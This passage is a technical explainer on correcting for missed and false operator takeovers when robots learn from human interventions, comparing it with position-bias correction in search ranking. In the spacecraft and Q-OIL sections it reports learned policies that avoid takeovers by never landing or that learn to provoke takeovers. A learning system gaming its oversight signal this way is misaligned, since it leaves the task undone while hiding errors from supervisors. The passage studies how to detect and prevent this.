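The rates can also change over time. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found in a driving-simulator study, *How Can I Trust You?*, that trust fell immediately after the automation failed, then fully recovered. Participants also took over more often on a high-risk drive than on a low-risk one, but the low-risk drive always came first, so practice may have affected that comparison.

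If an operator's false takeover rate fell from 7% to 3% as they got used to the robot, expected takeovers would fall by a third. An engineer who kept assuming a 5% rate would lower the estimated number of bad windows from 58 to 22, although the robot had not improved. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily indicate improvement.

### Measuring an operator's mistakes

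The engineer can measure c₊ by planting faults, without estimating separately how often the operator looks and how often they react. Vardasbi and colleagues made the same simplification for search, estimating two rates per position where Agarwal and colleagues estimated three.

Blind review can identify the false takeovers. Reviewers would watch recordings that stop just before a takeover, mixed with recordings of periods when the operator did not take over, and judge whether the robot needed help. If they knew which recordings ended in a takeover, they might defer to the operator. This procedure and the ones below are inferences from the statistics of the correction.

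Suppose that reviewers judge 49 of 100 transport takeovers necessary. At that rate, about 10.9 of the expected 22.2 takeovers would be necessary. Dividing 10.9 by a c₊ of 0.27 gives about 40 bad windows, without a separate estimate of c₋. Sampling uncertainty gives this estimate a range of about 32 to 48. The invented log has only about 22 transport takeovers, so collecting 100 would require a log four or five times as long.

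Reviewers can't see what the robot would have done next, because the takeover prevented it. In simulation, the engineer could let the robot continue from that point, as in the tunnel study. With a real robot, reviewers have to guess, and they may share the operator's misplaced trust or caution. Having two people review each recording would show how often they disagree, but not whether they make the same mistakes.

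Operators could also record why they took over. *Physical AI* distinguishes interventions that protect against danger from those that show the robot how to recover, and argues that logs need to record the intent. A precautionary takeover near a fragile part need not then count as evidence of a robot error.

Measuring every operator separately takes a lot of data. An engineer could start from the average rates and adjust them for each operator only as far as that operator's own data justify. The engineer could also have all the operators supervise the same recorded runs, including some with known errors, and compare both rates directly. People may be more careful or more relaxed with a recording than with a real robot, so the comparison between operators may be more reliable than the rates themselves.

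The engineer would have to repeat these measurements when the robot's policy changes or after a serious failure. If planted faults make operators more wary, the measured c₋ and c₊ could both be higher than their values in ordinary operation.

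## Where reweighting breaks down on a robot

The corrections so far treat the chance of noticing an error as a fixed rate for each phase of the task or each operator. A similar approach works in search because a user's chance of looking at a result depends mostly on its position, which the log records. But a robot's own behaviour can attract the operator's attention or escape it. Some faults are invisible to everyone, and each takeover changes the rest of the run. Training also changes the robot, so a rate that was right for one log may be wrong for the next.

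### Attention that depends on what the robot does

In the invented log, the operator watches 30% of the routine transport windows whether or not the robot is doing well. Real operators may look up because they hear a scrape or notice a sudden movement. Suppose they watch 60% of the bad transport windows, while the average over all transport windows stays at 30%. There would be 24 takeovers instead of 12, and an engineer who divided that count by the 30% average would estimate 80 bad windows, twice the true number of 40. If the errors are inconspicuous and the operator watches only 15% of the bad windows, there would be 6 takeovers and the estimate would fall to 20.

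| Bad windows watched | Good windows watched | Takeovers | Estimated bad windows, using 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 24 | 80 |
| 30% | 30% | 12 | 40 |
| 15% | 31% | 6 | 20 |

An eye tracker would record the same total, 240 watched windows, in all three cases.

Operators respond to what they see. Jiang and colleagues found that a robot struggling near walls, narrow passages or dead ends often prompted people to intervene. The robot's software can also direct operators' attention. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), 20 participants monitored an exploring robot on a map, checked the objects it had detected, and decided whether it needed help when an alert appeared. People this busy probably catch more of the faults that trigger an alert and fewer of the others. An engineer can allow for the alerts, because the log can record them, but not for faults that the alert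 system misses.

Search engineers have an easier problem. In the causal diagram from Luo and colleagues' analysis of overestimated attention, a search result's features determine both its relevance and the score the old ranking system gives it. The score determines the result's position, which determines whether users look. Relevance therefore affects attention only through position. To remove that effect, Luo and colleagues estimate the chance that users look at a position for every kind of result, then average over all kinds rather than over the results that usually appear there.

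On a robot, the quality of a movement can directly affect attention. The engineer can't compare windows of equal quality, because quality is what they are trying to learn from the log. This comparison between the causal structures of search and robot learning is an inference, and the search diagram is a simplification, since an eye-catching result may draw attention wherever it appears.

Planting faults avoids the error in the table because it measures the operator's attention while something is going wrong. If the operator catches 60% of the planted faults, dividing the 24 takeovers by 0.6 gives the correct count of 40 bad windows. But the measured rate applies only to one mix of faults. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors are obvious and the operator catches 50% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and the operator catches 10%. The operator takes over 12 times, for an overall rate of 30%. If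 a new policy then eliminates the obvious errors, the remaining 20 lead to 2 takeovers, and dividing by 0.3 gives an estimate of about 7 errors, a drop of more than 80% when the true number has only halved.

### When no correction of individual clicks can work

Oosterhuis proved a general limit on corrections that handle clicks one at a time. Suppose a method gives each click a value v₁ and each missing click a value v₀, then averages these values over many searches to estimate a result's relevance. The values may depend on how the page displayed the result, but not on its relevance, which is still unknown. If P is the chance of a click, then for a given display:

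1. The average is P × v₁ + (1 − P) × v₀.
2. Collecting the terms in P gives v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) × P, which is a straight line in P.
3. For this to equal the relevance every time, P must itself be a straight-line function of relevance.

Propensity weighting and the affine correction are both of this kind. The cascade model meets the condition, because the chance of a click is the result's relevance times the chance that the user clicked nothing above it.

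A user who compares all the results and picks one may not meet this condition. In one standard model of choice, the chance of picking a result is its relevance divided by the total relevance on the page. If the relevances of the other results add up to 0.5, a result with a relevance of 0.25 gets clicked in 33% of searches. At a relevance of 0.5 it gets clicked in 50%, and at 0.75 in 60%. Each equal increase in relevance adds fewer clicks than the last, and no choice of v₁ and v₀ can correct for this for every result.

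For robots, this limit matters less if the goal is only to count bad windows. If every window is either good or bad, there are only two takeover rates, and a straight line always fits two points. The correction then fails only if those rates change, as they did when the new policy removed the conspicuous errors.

Estimating the severity of errors is harder. In MILE, the chance of a takeover rises along an S-shaped curve as the operator's own action becomes better than the robot's. With an effort cost of 1, an operator takes over 84% of the time if all of a policy's errors have a gap of 2. If half of a second policy's errors have a gap of 1 and half a gap of 3, the average is still 2, but the operator takes over only 74% of the time. Averaging corrected takeovers would therefore rate the first policy's errors as more serious, even though the two policies' errors are equally serious on average.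 Applying Oosterhuis's limit to severity in this way is an inference.

Click models and intervention models don't correct events one at a time, and Oosterhuis found no comparable limit on the behaviour they can describe. He also found no general guarantee that they recover the right answer. In his example with four results and two rankings, an engineer who knows every click probability can work out that one result is twice as relevant as another, but not how relevant either is. He recommends replacing the term "unbiased" with "debiased" or "click-based". In practice, even methods proven unbiased usually use clipped weights, which makes them biased again.

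### Faults that nobody can see

Weighting also works only if every relevant result has some chance of being seen. Many services show only the top few results, so anything below the cut-off gets no clicks to weight. *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) solves this for services that vary their lists from one search to the next.

Suppose a service shows five results. One relevant result appears in fifth place in a random quarter of searches and isn't shown in the rest. Users look at fifth place 40% of the time, so 100 searches produce 10 clicks. Ordinary weighting counts each click as 1/0.4, or 2.5, for a total of 25 instead of 100. The policy-aware method divides each click by the chance that the service shows the result and the user looks at it, which is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. Each click then counts as 10, for a total of 100.

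The engineer must know how often the service shows each list, and every relevant result must sometimes appear where users look. In Oosterhuis and de Rijke's experiments, learning from the top five results in this way worked as well as learning from the full ranking.

Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, use a method that the economist James Heckman developed for samples that leave people out. For example, data on wages cover only people with jobs, which distorts estimates of how education affects pay. The search version has two stages:

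1. Using the features of both shown and unshown results, estimate the chance that the system shows each one.
2. Predict clicks from the features and an extra term that is larger for results with a low chance of appearing.

The extra term is about 0.2 for a result with a 90% chance of appearing and about 1.8 for one with a 10% chance. An unlikely result that appears anyway may have merit that its features don't capture, and that merit could also attract clicks. The extra term keeps the model from attributing the merit's effect on clicks to the features.

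The method assumes that the unrecorded influences on whether a result appears and whether it gets clicked follow a joint normal distribution. In their tests, Ovaisi and colleagues used the same features in both stages, so the correction depended heavily on that assumption. The method also assumes that users see every result on the page.

In a test with simulated clicks on rated Yahoo searches, the method beat propensity weighting when users looked at the tenth result at least 10% of the time. Propensity weighting did better when position bias was more severe and users looked at the tenth result only about 3% of the time. At the 10% and 3% settings, merging the rankings from both methods beat either one alone for almost every cut-off.

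Randomly varying what operators see could help estimate how often some robot faults occur. Suppose only a side camera shows the underside of the gripper, the camera is on during a random tenth of shifts, and the operator catches 60% of the faults it shows. The operator then catches 6% of these faults overall, so three takeovers would give an estimate of 50 faults, although an estimate from so few takeovers would be very rough. Applying policy-aware weighting to robots in this way is an inference from its use in search.

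But suppose the gripper sometimes squeezes a part hard enough to crack it internally. No camera shows the crack, so the detection rate is zero for every operator on every shift. Heckman's method can't fill this gap either. In search, users could still judge a result below the cut-off if they saw it, and similar results that they did see show how its features relate to clicks. Operators have never taken over in response to an internal crack, so the engineer would have to assume that crushing a part resembles some visible error, such as swinging too wide.

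Even a perfect reweighting of the takeovers accounts only for the kinds of error that an operator could have noticed. To detect other faults, the engineer needs a different source of evidence, such as a force sensor in the gripper or an inspection of finished parts.

### What a takeover cuts off

Clicking on a search result doesn't change the results below it, but an operator who takes over replaces whatever the robot would have done next. The log therefore can't show whether the robot would have recovered or what other errors it would have made. Statisticians call this censoring because the record stops before the outcome is known.

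Censoring can make a robot look better than it is. Suppose that in 20 of 100 runs a robot grips its part crookedly while carrying it. If nobody intervenes, the robot fails to insert 16 of those 20 parts and 8 of the other 80, for a total of 24 failures. An operator who notices a crooked grip takes over and finishes the run by hand.

| Crooked grips caught | Runs in which the robot attempts insertion | Expected failures | Failure rate |
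|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 50% | 90 | 16 | 18% |
| 90% | 82 | 9.6 | 12% |

The robot hasn't changed, but closer supervision during transport has halved its apparent failure rate at insertion.

Weighting can correct this if the log records which grips were crooked. If the operator catches half of them, the engineer counts each remaining crooked run twice, which restores the original 20 and gives a failure rate of 24%. Medical statisticians use the same idea for patients who leave a trial early, but its application to robots is an inference. Weighting fails if the operator catches every crooked grip, because the log then has no record of what happens when a crooked grip is left alone.

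The same gap arises in training. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* compares two ways to record a takeover that stops the robot. The training program can treat the run as finished, with no further reward, or as cut short, and add an estimate of the reward still to come. In a test with no penalty for takeovers, a policy trained the first way still learned to avoid them because each one ended its rewards, and its success rate collapsed. The second way avoids this problem but requires estimating the missing rewards from other runs.

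Rewarding a robot for a takeover can also reinforce the actions that led to it. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for steps under human control, to encourage it to explore what the human did. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass part of that bonus to the steps before the takeover, so the robot would learn to get into situations where a human has to take over.

Their method, Q-OIL, prevents this by learning two scores. The first uses only the task reward. The second adds the bonus to the current step but takes its estimate of the future from the first, so the bonus can't spread to earlier steps. They report success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer, which fits their finding that human corrections are often poor.

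Neighbouring windows also provide less evidence than the same number of independent windows. Suppose the 40 bad transport windows come from 10 runs, each with the same bad swing four times, and the operator watches either all four or none. Dividing the number of takeovers by 0.3 still gives 40 on average, but the standard deviation of the estimate doubles, from 9.7 to about 19. An engineer who treats the windows as independent will be too confident in the result.

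### Logs that the trained system has shaped

Each time a recommender system is retrained, it learns partly from clicks on what the previous version showed. In *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery*, Khenissi, Boujelbene and Nasraoui (2020) use the term "blind spot" for groups of items that a user would like but has never seen. They show that a user's average rate of discovering new groups can shrink exponentially with retraining.

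Their proof assumes that users find items only through the system and rate everything they see, and that the system gives the highest ranks to the groups closest to what the user has already seen. The last assumption leaves no room for exploration. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) found that, in its model, even a perfectly accurate system often pushed users' interests to extremes quickly. The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a supply of new items that grew at least linearly over time.

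In robot learning, unlike in search and recommendation, the log is partly meant to change. DAgger deliberately collects data from the situations each new policy reaches, but detection rates from the old log may not apply there.

In the earlier example of the front and back routes, training a policy to avoid takeovers could make it choose the back route, where it errs more often but the operator notices less. Suppose the first log has 100 runs on each route. The robot makes 30 errors and the operator takes over 15 times, a detection rate of 50%. After training, the robot takes the back route in all 200 runs. It makes 40 errors, but the operator notices only 30% of them and takes over 12 times. Dividing the 12 takeovers by the old rate of 50% gives 24 errors, so the robot seems to have improved even though it has become worse. Dividing by the back route's rate of 30% gives the correct answer,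 40.

The operator's attention can create its own feedback loop. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes a simulation of predictive policing in which officers went each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The crimes they discovered there were added to the data, so the system kept sending officers to the same districts. The researchers corrected for this by making a district less likely to receive officers as its discovered crimes entered the data.

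The same could happen with two robots that each make 20 errors a week. An operator who watches the first 60% of the time and the second 40% would take control 12 times on the first and 8 times on the second. If they then spent all their time watching the first, they would take control 20 times on it and never on the second. The second robot would appear flawless, and they would see nothing in the log to make them check it. This is an inference from the policing simulation.

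Random exploration is riskier on a robot than in a recommender, because an unfamiliar movement can break something. It is safer to randomise when the operator watches closely. A company could choose some periods at random for close supervision, regardless of how often operators had taken over before, so that no robot or phase of the task goes unwatched for long.

There is little direct evidence on how such loops develop. According to *Human-AI Coevolution*, researchers mostly use existing data to validate theoretical models, because they lack records of what a system recommended, how users reacted and how the system was retrained at each stage. A robot team could keep equivalent records by storing the policy version with every run and noting which runs went into each round of training.

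### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

Correcting for missed errors doesn't help if takeovers provide too little information about the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* shows this with a simulated spacecraft. A supervisor takes over when the craft descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid takeovers by landing gently or by staying in the air. RLIF, whose only reward signal is a penalty for takeovers, learned to stay in the air.

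The paper explains the problem geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Together, the points form a solid with flat faces. The average takeover rate changes linearly across this solid, so the policies with the fewest takeovers form a corner, an edge or a face. This set contains only the best policy if the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot departs from the one best action, but if they intervene only in a few dangerous situations, it is a large face that includes many useless policies.

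Something else has to choose among them. The paper's method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), stays close to an earlier policy that already knows part of the task, such as one trained on demonstrations. It maximises the discounted sum, over all steps, of:

−(chance of a takeover) − ω × (difference from the earlier policy)

The difference measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the earlier policy's. RLIF corresponds to an ω of zero. The spacecraft landed with RIFT, which uses a small ω, 0.001 in most tests, so that avoiding takeovers comes first and the earlier policy decides among the remaining options.

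The researchers then made the simulated supervisor less reliable.

| Problem with the takeovers | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 80% missed at each step | 31% | 99% |
| 99% missed at each step | 20% | 95% |
| At least one false takeover in 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| At least one false takeover in 98% of runs | 43% | 78% |
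| At least one false takeover in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied between training runs, with margins of error of up to 25 percentage points, so small differences in its column mean little. RIFT's results varied much less, and they show that a useful starting policy can make up for long delays as well as missed errors.

RIFT depends on what the earlier policy has learned. It hardly changed a policy that had learned only from takeover penalties and had a success rate of nearly 50%. RIFT also can't learn about faults that never prompt a takeover. When the supervisor judged only horizontal movement, some of RIFT's policies crashed into the ground.

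No people took part in these tests. Human operators might object to a spacecraft that never lands, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over when progress stalls.

The tests also used far more data than a person could supervise. Training ran for 2.5 million steps, compared with about 200,000 from all eight participants combined in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study. In a training run that long, a supervisor who misses 99% of errors can still catch many of them. An operator with the same miss rate would have about a two-in-three chance of catching none of the 40 bad transport windows in the invented log.

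## Testing whether a correction helped

Every correction depends on assumptions about the operator that may be wrong, so an engineer has to check whether it produces a better robot. Such a check can be misleading. In search research, corrections for position bias did well on simulated clicks for years, but several of the best-known ones made little difference on clicks from a large commercial search engine.

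### What happened on Baidu's clicks

The Chinese search engine Baidu has released records of more than 1.2 billion search sessions, along with expert ratings of nearly 400,000 pairs of queries and documents. In the dataset creators' own tests, none of four standard corrections ranked documents significantly better overall than a naive model. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) reran the comparison in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* because the original rankers scored lower than a random ordering, the propensities came from a software library instead of Baidu's own data, and about a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful text.

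They removed the placeholders, estimated the propensities from the clicks and trained on about 1.8 million sessions. They compared six corrections, including inverse propensity weighting, the dual learning algorithm and regression-based expectation-maximisation, with naive rankers that used the same training losses. The experts had rated documents from 0 to 4, and the ranking score gives more credit for putting highly rated documents near the top.

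| How the ranker learns | Score without correction | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|
| From each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| From the whole list at once | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| From pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 |

These scores are for rankers that used features from a language model the researchers trained themselves. Changing how the ranker learned made much more difference than correcting for position bias. BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by how well their words match the query, scored 9.54 without learning from any clicks.

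The corrections improved click prediction. With simpler word-matching features, a two-tower model reduced the penalty for wrong click predictions from 0.247 to 0.228, but its ranking score fell slightly, from 6.76 to 6.70. An engineer who judged the model only by its click predictions would have concluded that the correction helped.

Hager and colleagues also applied corrections while training language models from scratch. A model that learned from whole lists without correction scored best, at 8.48. Inverse propensity weighting lowered the score to 7.45, and the dual learning algorithm lowered it to 7.80. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference.

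Position bias was clearly present in the data, since four ways of estimating it gave similar results. Hager and colleagues consider several other explanations:

- Users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows.
- The rankers trained on Baidu's top ten results, but the experts also rated documents from much further down.
- Only 12.7% of the queries with expert ratings appeared in the training data.
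- Baidu's ranking was already good, which makes it harder to separate relevance from position.
- Experts and users may disagree about which documents are useful.

The study can't show which of these matters most. If experts and users disagree, a correction could recover users' preferences accurately and still get a poor score. Hager and colleagues also stress that their findings apply only to this dataset.

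### Later results on real clicks

Some newer corrections have done better on Baidu's data, though the gains are small. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* that among sessions with a click, about two thirds had one click, a third had two and only 1.2% had more. Someone who has found one good document has little reason to open another, so many of the results they saw and didn't click were probably relevant too.

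Their method, DualIPW, therefore adds a third chance to the usual two:

P(click on a result) = P(user looks) × P(result is relevant) × P(search gets a click)

It estimates the third chance from the pattern of clicks and divides each click by both the first and the third. This gives less weight to searches that probably contain many relevant results without clicks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the scores for the top ten results were:

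| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| DualIPW | 0.502 |
| Dual learning algorithm | 0.495 |
| No correction | 0.495 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.493 |
| BM25 | 0.477 |
| Propensity Ratio Scoring | 0.409 |

Here the naive ranker beat BM25, perhaps because its inputs included a relevance score from a pre-trained language model.

Propensity Ratio Scoring did worst because it treats a missing click as stronger evidence against a result that users probably saw. Baidu puts good results near the top, where users see them, so the method penalised many of the best documents. This suggests that the same thing could happen on a robot if an engineer gave extra weight to silence in closely watched phases. If an operator saw a small fault during insertion but waited for the robot to recover, the extra weight on that silence would teach the policy to repeat the fault.

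Two other papers also report gains. *RewardRank* (2025) describes a ranker that learns from whether a list gets any click at all. The ranker scored 8.42 on Baidu's expert ratings, above the 8.23 of the best ranker in the earlier table but below the 9.54 that Hager and colleagues reported for BM25. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems* (Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, 2025) predicts each result's old position from its features, then uses the difference between the predicted and actual positions to account for position bias when learning from clicks. It reports better results than existing corrections on simulated clicks and real data.

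Results from another search engine, Sogou, are similar to Baidu's. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, trained rankers on about 260,000 queries. For the top ten results, the naive ranker scored 0.867, the dual learning algorithm 0.866 and the best correction 0.868. Unconfounded propensity estimation improved the choice of the first result from 0.699 to 0.725. A ranker trained on relevance labels from a language model scored 0.882 for the top ten, so a separate source of labels helped more than any correction. Clicks remained slightly better for the most common queries.

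### Why simulated clicks were weak evidence

Islam and colleagues describe the usual way to simulate clicks. Researchers start with documents that experts have rated and train a simple ranker on 1% of the ratings. A simulated user looks at each result with a probability of one divided by its position. If they look, they click with a probability that depends on the expert's rating, for example 20% for a rating of 2, 47% for a 3 and 100% for a 4. Researchers then correct the clicks and test the new ranker against the experts' ratings.

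A correction based on the position-based model should do well in such a test, because the simulated users pay attention exactly as that model assumes. They also can't disagree with the experts, since their clicks are generated from the experts' ratings. The simple ranker leaves many relevant documents low in the list, which gives the correction much more room to improve the results than it would have on a commercial search engine.

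Simulations can also make a method look worse than it is. Some researchers had reported that two-tower models performed worse when a better ranking system had collected the clicks. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager and colleagues attribute this partly to a flawed simulation, which produced better rankings by sorting documents by the experts' ratings.

Even a large real dataset may lack the information a test requires. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) proposes a correction for differences between users, but Baidu's data don't identify users, so the paper simulates them. A robot team that wants to test corrections for individual operators should record who supervised each run.

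Robot researchers rely on simulated supervisors too. Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning used only simulated supervisors in its noise tests. In Q-OIL, simulated supervisors and real people ranked the learning methods the same way on only two tasks. A simulation can show that a correction works when the correction's assumptions hold, and how quickly it fails when they don't, but checking whether those assumptions are true requires data from real operators.

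### Tests on randomly chosen items

Recommender researchers can test corrections more fairly by using people's ratings of randomly selected items. Ordinary test data have the same bias as the training data because people choose what to watch, buy or rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey that compared people's ratings of songs or other items they had chosen with their ratings of randomly selected ones. People tended to choose items they liked, and were more likely to rate items that were particularly good or bad. A model that favours popular items can therefore do well on ordinary test data even if it poorly predicts what people would think of the rest.

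The Yahoo song ratings described earlier, known as Yahoo R3, avoid this by testing on randomly selected songs. Coat does the same for coats in an online shop, and KuaiRand contains people's responses to random videos that the Kuaishou app inserted into their feeds.

On Yahoo R3, Saito and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or 5 as relevant. Their clipped estimator put 9.6% more of the relevant songs in the top five than exposure matrix factorisation did, and its average precision was 26.6% higher. For the less popular half of the songs, it beat the best alternative by 6.4% and 11.2% on the same two measures.

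They tuned the models on self-chosen songs rather than the random ratings, and weighted those songs by the same popularity-based propensities they used in training. This is better than ignoring the bias, but an error in the propensities would affect both training and tuning. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) warns that tuning on uncorrected clicks can also lead an engineer to choose a worse ranker. A small set of randomly chosen, independently rated examples would avoid both problems.

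### Auditing the silent windows

The robot equivalent is to pick silent windows at random and have people judge them. This audit is an inference from recommender research. The invented log has 788 silent windows in routine transport. Suppose reviewers watch 200 of them and find 7 bad ones.

Each silent window had a 200/788 chance of being sampled, so each bad window found represents 788/200, or 3.94, bad windows. The seven found represent about 28 missed bad windows, and adding the 12 takeovers gives 40. This is still inverse propensity weighting, but the engineer chose the propensity, so doesn't have to estimate how often the operator was watching.

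The 95% range for missed errors is 13 to 52, so adding the 12 takeovers gives 25 to 64 bad windows in total. The estimated detection rate, which is the 12 takeovers divided by the total number of bad windows, is 30%, with a range from about 19% to 48%. This is about as precise as the estimate from 50 planted faults.

The audit can also show when planted faults are easier to notice than real ones. In the earlier example, the operator caught planted faults twice as often as real errors, so the estimate based on planted faults was 28 missed errors when there were really 68. An audit of 200 silent windows would then find about 17 bad ones instead of the 7 expected from that estimate, a sign that the planted faults were too obvious.

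As in the blind review of takeovers, the engineer should mix silent clips with clips that stop just before a takeover, so that reviewers don't know what the operator did. Both kinds would need the same range of lengths so that reviewers can't tell them apart by length. After recording a first judgment, reviewers could watch the seconds that followed a silent clip to see whether the robot recovered, since nobody interrupted it.

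If two reviewers each spend 30 seconds on every clip, auditing 200 silent windows takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of reviewer time, which is longer than the invented log of less than 3 hours. For a log this small, one person could instead watch all 788 windows in a little over 2 hours.

Auditing a sample makes more sense for a large log, because the precision depends mainly on how many windows the reviewers watch rather than on the log's length. In a log a hundred times as long, if reviewers found 7 bad windows in a sample of 200 silent ones, the estimated error rate for silent windows would be between about 1.4% and 7.1%. Finding 28 in a sample of 800 would narrow the range to between about 2.3% and 5%.

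Reviewers' mistakes can matter as much as chance. Their false alarms distort the result just as an operator's false takeovers do. If reviewers catch every bad window but also reject 2% of the good ones, they will report about 11 bad windows in 200 on average, and the engineer will estimate 43 missed errors instead of 28. Checking every rejected window again would remove many of these false alarms and take little extra work. It wouldn't find the bad windows that reviewers had accepted, so the engineer should also include some windows with known errors to measure how many they miss.

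Video won't show that the gripper has cracked a part internally, and a reviewer can't tell from it whether the operator looked away, failed to recognise an error or decided to wait. Reviewers with time to replay a clip may object to movements that no operator would consider worth correcting. As with Baidu's experts and users, reviewers and operators may be applying different standards, so the engineer should agree on a written definition of a bad window before the audit begins.

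### Comparing ways to use silence

The audit measures how many errors the silent windows contain, but not whether a correction improves the policy. To test that, the engineer could train four policies on the same log.

| Policy | What it does with silent windows |
|---|---|
| Discard | Leaves them out and copies only the operator's corrections |
| Trust | Copies them with the same weight as takeovers |
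| Down-weight | Gives all the silent windows together the same weight as all the takeovers |
| Correct | Copies them, but uses the detection rate to cancel the effect of hidden errors |

A test of a correction should keep everything else the same, including the type of model, its inputs and the effort spent on tuning. Teams in competitions on Baidu's data reported large improvements, but they had changed several things at once, so nobody could tell how much the corrections had contributed.

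The comparison should also count the time spent measuring the detection rate. If planting faults and reviewing clips takes four hours, the other three policies should get four more hours of supervised operation. Otherwise the correction might win only because it used more human effort. A fifth policy could use those hours for full demonstrations, as Mandlekar and colleagues did in their comparison.

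Each policy should perform the task without an operator correcting it, because takeovers hide what the robot would have done. Where that is unsafe, a supervisor could stop the robot under fixed rules and count each stop as a failure. The policies should run in random order from the same starting positions, and whoever judges success shouldn't know which policy is running.

The main measures should be task success and the error rate from a random audit of the test runs. Takeover rate is a poor substitute because it can fall even if the robot hasn't improved. Better predictions of takeovers don't prove that the correction helped either, as the two-tower model's results on Baidu's clicks showed.

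Small tests can miss a useful improvement. With 32 trials, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90%, the engineer needs about 200 trials per policy. Detecting a fall in the audited error rate from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 windows per policy, and more if errors cluster in the same runs. Training each policy several times would show how much the results depend on chance.

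A single shared log can't show how the policies would affect later data collection. If the correction does well, the engineer could let each policy collect its own data for several rounds, with equal operator time, and repeat the audit after each round. These audits would reveal any change in the detection rate before the next correction relies on it.

### Signs that the correction is failing

One warning sign is that a few takeovers have most of the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 12 transport takeovers all have the same weight, 3.33, so their effective sample size is 12. Adding one takeover with a weight of 50 reduces it to about 3. The policy would then depend mostly on that one moment, so the engineer should watch it before trusting the result.

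The result can also change greatly within the plausible range of detection rates. In the example of the bend, a detection rate of 48% would leave the robot 3.8 mm too wide, while 19% would send it 6 mm too far the other way. The engineer should train policies at the best estimate and at both ends of the range. If the corrected policy beats simple down-weighting at only one of these rates, the test hasn't shown that the correction helps.

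The engineer can also train a policy with deliberately wrong detection rates, for instance by swapping the rates for transport and insertion. If that policy does as well as the corrected one, the improvement probably came from something other than accurate rates, such as giving more weight to takeovers in general.
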